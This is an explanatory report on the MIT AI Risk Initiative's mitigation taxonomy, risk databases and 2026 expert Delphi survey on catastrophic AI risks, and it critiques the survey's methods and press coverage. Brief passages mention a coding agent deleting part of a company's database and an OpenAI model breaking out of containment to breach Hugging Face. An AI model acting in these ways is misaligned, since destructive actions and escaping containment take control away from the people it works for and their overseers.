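This exercise was quicker and less thorough than the Repository. The team picked 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, without a systematic search, and extracted 831 mitigations from them. The documents included the *International AI Safety Report*, a draft European code of practice and a Californian bill.

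They had hoped to save time with language models, a subject on which Saeri had co-written an article in 2024. The models sometimes invented mitigations, combined several or left some out, so people extracted them instead. The models were more useful for suggesting how to classify an item, since a human could accept or change each suggestion.

No single existing classification seemed good enough to start from, so the team took the mitigations from four documents and tried grouping them in several ways: by stage of risk management, by stage in the life of an AI system, by who acts, by which risk they address, and by whether they change the technology or people's behaviour. A mix of the system's life stages and the split between technology and people fit the most items. After three rounds of revision, the scheme had four categories and 23 subcategories.

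| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38) |

Saeri usually asks who needs to do what differently, and this scheme covers the "what" much better than the "who". For example, it defines staged deployment as releasing a system step by step, with safety checks before each expansion, but doesn't specify whether a developer, a customer or a regulator should insist on it. The scheme also doesn't link each action to the risks it would reduce. Saeri and colleagues call making those links a critical next step.

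The percentages are also easy to misread because the totals depend heavily on how finely two bodies divided their advice. One document from the US standards agency NIST and one from the British government supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, or 45%. Only nine mitigations concern model alignment, meaning technical methods to make AI systems follow human values and intentions, but one item can stand for a whole field of research while a standards document may use ten for one set of procedures. The low count therefore isn't evidence that alignment is unimportant or that researchers neglect it.

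Some of the categories overlap because the field hasn't agreed on what its terms mean. All 13 documents discuss risk management, for instance, but they differ on what it includes. Testing, disclosure and monitoring can all be parts of risk management, yet each has its own subcategory. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" to a question about enterprise risk management.

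The team could not classify 16 mitigations. Several concerned a company's safety culture, which is hard to turn into a specific action by a specific person. Saeri and colleagues recommend studying how such conditions affect whether formal safeguards work. Their scheme doesn't include how well any mitigation works or what it costs, and most of its sources concern developers of the most capable systems. A company could use the scheme to identify options but would need other evidence to choose among them.

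### Incidents, laws and organisations

The Initiative's other databases go beyond what authors say could happen. Mylius's incident tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. According to a profile from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, the tracker covers all the incidents in that collection and sorts them by risk domain, severity and relevance to national security. This adds the measure of severity that the Repository lacks, but only for reported harms.

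The governance map covers laws and other policy documents. The team made it with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that maintains AGORA, a dataset of such documents. A language model rates each document against the Repository's subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain*, the documents most often cover security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered include the concentration of power, AI welfare and multi-agent risks, and risk frameworks also tend to omit the last two. As with the Repository, these are counts of documents, and a single binding law could do more about a risk than dozens of guidelines that mention it.

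Another project, the AI Risk Index, reviews how influential companies and other organisations are responding to the risks. FutureTech wants its new senior researcher to carry out systematic reviews for the index, searching for organisations' responses and coding them. Of the databases, the index is probably the closest to Saeri's interest in what people actually do, but public documents can at best show what an organisation says it does. The University of Queensland's *AI Risk Index* lists an end date of 2027 for the MIT grant for this work.

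The team has also built a prototype, the Risk Navigator, that links risks, incidents, governance documents and mitigations. If the links are sound, a user could look up a kind of risk and find recorded cases and proposed responses. This would fill part of the gap that Saeri and colleagues identified in their classification.

### Who uses the work

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users, 360 citations and 50 talks and other engagements, including talks at NIST and the US financial regulator, the SEC. These figures are self-reported, and website visits are weak evidence of influence. The Initiative also says that the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts, cited its work in both 2025 and 2026. According to Noetel's University of Queensland profile, the Australian government cited the Repository in its proposal for mandatory AI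 guardrails. Both claims come from people connected to the project, but anyone can check them against public documents.

Other organisations have paid attention to the repository. The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) presents it as a project for that year's AI Action Summit. Victoria McCarron of the law firm Burges Salmon summarised the fourth version in *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*, which also refers to previous updates. The AI Incident Database hosts the two classifications on its site, which is evidence of practical use, but its founder, Sean McGregor, advises the Initiative, so this evidence is not wholly independent.

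The clearest sign of use by a company comes from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, says in a testimonial on the Initiative's website that the firm built its framework of controls partly on the Repository and the mitigation classification. The project chose which testimonials to publish, but Eisenberg's published work supports this one. His *Unified Control Framework* (2025) links one control to the risk of "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", the exact name of a Repository subdomain. That framework was also one of the 13 documents in Saeri's mitigation study, so some of the agreement between the Initiative's lists of risks and responses comes from the Initiative's own earlier influence. Neither the testimonial nor the framework shows whether Credo AI's customers have changed how they build or use AI as a result.

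## The expert study of which AI risks matter most, 2025 to 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues tried to rank the Repository's 24 kinds of risk in a working paper published in June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about how much harm each risk could do by 2030, who is most vulnerable to it and who should deal with it.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may change their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading others' reasons can clear up disagreements caused by misunderstanding the question.

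### The panel and the three rounds

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team emailed people from its own database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. Of the 826 people it invited in these ways, 163 completed the survey. The other 109 or so participants presumably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form.

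Among participants who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at the companies building the most advanced AI. About 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America.

In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and, if they wished, their reasons. In October they saw charts of the panel's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. They did the same in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. The team filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave the answers unchanged.

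Some experts thought AI had no real goals, according to a summary of views on misaligned AI. One panellist replied in the comments with an anecdote about a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database while working on a larger task. The panellist argued that the agent was pursuing something that conflicted with what people wanted, whether or not it had goals in the human sense.

For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. The number claiming expertise was 163 for lack of transparency, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 for environmental harm. Different people therefore judged different risks, so a risk might score highly because its specialists are a particularly worried group. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas.

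One question partly avoids this problem, because all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th for severity.

### How the experts rated severity

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each seemed over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democracy. The table below shows the levels for two of these areas and two invented sets of answers.

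| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Invented risk A | Invented risk B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | 5% | 4% |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | 16% | 13% |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | 25.5% | 30% |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | 32% | 36.4% |
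| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | 21.5% | 16.6% |
| Mean severity | | | 3.49 | 3.49 |

The mean is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. For risk A this is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.255 + 4 × 0.32 + 5 × 0.215, or 3.49. Risk B has about five percentage points less probability of catastrophe but more probability on levels 3 and 4, so its mean is the same to two decimal places.

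The catastrophic percentages in the example are the panel's real averages for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, which both had a mean severity of 3.49. The mean treats every step on the scale as equal, but the financial thresholds rise roughly a hundredfold at each step. The probability of catastrophe is therefore a more useful measure for anyone mainly worried about the worst outcomes.

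The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These were the five with the highest mean severity, with 95% confidence intervals for the panel's average in brackets:

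| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

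"Dangerous capabilities" means an AI system can do things such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

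The intervals overlap so much that the order within the top five means little. The list also depends on ranking risks by mean severity. Misaligned AI isn't on it, but Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by eight percentage points to 9%. This implies about 17% under business as usual, which is higher than the figure for false information. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) was therefore wrong to say that the five stood out for their higher probabilities.

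With pragmatic mitigations, the experts still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All five are close enough to 10% that a slightly different panel might have put a different number of risks above it. The experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance. That includes AI welfare, although the scale had no category for harm to AI systems and the researchers caution against reading much into its ratings.

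Competitive dynamics fell by more than half, a larger percentage drop than for dangerous capabilities or power centralisation. One panellist thought there were "very easy things" that companies could do to slow the race, such as founding a mutual insurer through which they would police one another. But risks that start higher have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from the panellists' belief that some risks are easier to reduce.

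### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor on five-point scales. Vulnerability combined an actor's involvement with AI and how badly it would suffer if something went wrong. Responsibility combined an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm.

| Actor | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
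|---|---|---|
| AI users | 4 to 5 | At most moderate |
| Members of the public and others affected by AI | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Not summarised | 4 to 5 |
| Providers of computing power and data | 2 | Comparatively low |

For these ratings, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself (the paper's supplement gives 50% instead of 60%). Experts reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. This difference is partly due to the definition. Since 5 is the top of the scale, about half the answers must be 5 for the median to be 5, so these ratings are already close to the 60% requirement, while a median of 3 is possible with far fewer 3s.

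The researchers set no such rule for severity, and report that experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was. One panellist put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, while the panel's average was about 14%. It would therefore be wrong to say that the experts agreed on 18 potentially catastrophic risks.

Some of the disagreement over responsibility was about what the word means. One panellist compared regulators to judges, who are responsible for holding criminals to account but not for the crimes. Another argued that chatbot makers shouldn't have to look after call-centre workers who lose their jobs, because the firms that replace them make that decision. The survey asked for a single rating, so its results can't show whether experts meant that developers should act, could act or had caused the problem.

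The people most vulnerable to a risk are often not the ones responsible for preventing it. Passengers suffer most in a plane crash, for example, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. Saeri and colleagues argue that AI is different because the usual ways of making responsible parties act, such as enforceable standards and liability, are new or missing. A developer that slows down to improve safety also bears the cost alone, though everyone benefits. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action isn't enough.

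This conclusion is plausible, but it comes mainly from economic theory. The survey didn't measure developers' incentives, and the panel rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable themselves, because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. The panel also included few people from the groups it held most responsible.

In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery as saying that a key aim of the study was to find out "who needs to do what differently", a phrase Saeri had used before. The study reports experts' views on who needs to act, but not on what they should do differently, because the researchers never asked which mitigations would work or what they would cost.

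The experts also rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) calls the information sector "information technology", but the survey also included publishing, film and broadcasting in that sector and put IT consultants in another.

### What counts as a catastrophe

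The probabilities are averages of what the panel believed, and nobody has observed how often such catastrophes happen. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe 10% as a reference point for comparing risks, and small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below it.

The figures are especially hard to interpret because a catastrophe can mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. Taken literally, the first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to estimate. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot with six experts because some kinds of damage already exceeded that amount. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level.

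Even $100 billion may be a low threshold if losses add up over five years. One panellist, who appears to have read it as $20 billion a year, wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts all losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025, with or without AI, at nearly $21 billion. Another panellist pointed out that a year's unemployment for a million software engineers on $100,000 would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. An expert thinking of such cases could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

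Press reports left out much of this detail. Axios reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although it gave the full definition further down. International Business Times said in the headline of *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities, mistaking an average probability of about 20% for the share of experts who held that view.

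The researchers note in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the 24 probabilities cannot be added together. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all described the same possible event, it would be 10%. The real risks overlap and can cause one another, and the survey didn't ask about the overall chance of catastrophe.

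The study drew little outside criticism when Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented it on the EA Forum, but one reader, Vasco Grilo, raised an important problem by asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered the same harms from every source, not just AI. If they hardly changed, AI might merely have become involved in dangers that already existed.

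A panellist had made a similar point about a formula for estimating kidney function. It works less well for some patients, who may die waiting for a transplant as a result. But if the alternative is an expensive test they couldn't get, it's unclear how many of those deaths the formula causes. The paper lists many limitations but doesn't discuss the lack of a baseline, without which it's impossible to say how much of the estimated harm AI would add.

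### Mitigations, forecasters and the events of 2026

The experts also had different mitigations in mind. One assumed major new regulation, including controls on computing power and compulsory testing before release, while another thought of "small scale pragmatic tinkering". The researchers kept their description of the mitigations short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on numbers that meant little to them. That is a reasonable concern, but it means that the fall from 21.5% to 12% isn't an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

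The way the panel was selected could also have raised the figures. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than other AI experts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) do. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. This is a weak test, since 20% is within an order of magnitude of 2%.

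A better comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in May and June 2026 asked experts and superforecasters about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups also gave a one-in-four chance by 2031, apparently assuming that such an event happens by 2050. If that reading is correct, their overall chance by 2031 is about 16% to 18%.

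This is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths would be enough and any AI cause would count. The Delphi panel could include intangible harms and perhaps losses that build up gradually, which may explain some of the difference. The institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 much lower, at between 0.08% and 1% depending on how fast AI advances.

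The Delphi answers also predate the AI advances of 2026. In June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, and in July an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Knowing about the breach might have made the panel more worried about dangerous capabilities. The suspension, however, was the kind of new measure that business as usual was supposed to exclude.

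### Authorship and funding

The contribution statement credits Saeri, Slattery and Thompson with the original idea. It also credits Saeri with administering the project, running the survey, managing the data, and reviewing and editing the paper, but not with the statistical analysis. Noetel wrote the first draft, worked on the methods and analysis, and is the corresponding author. Graham also worked on the analysis. FutureTech's publication page lists the paper as Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, as if he were the only author.

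Many of the 188 authors were panel members. Several authors had earlier links to Saeri's work, including Greg Sadler from the Australian campaign and Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI. They are too few to have changed the averages much, but their inclusion shows that the team recruited partly from circles already close to it.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting. Two bank employees are co-authors, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two of the bank's staff joined the panel. A bank uses AI, so it could benefit from a finding that developers and regulators bear most of the responsibility. But two of 272 panellists could hardly have produced that result, and the team has published its data so others can check the analysis.
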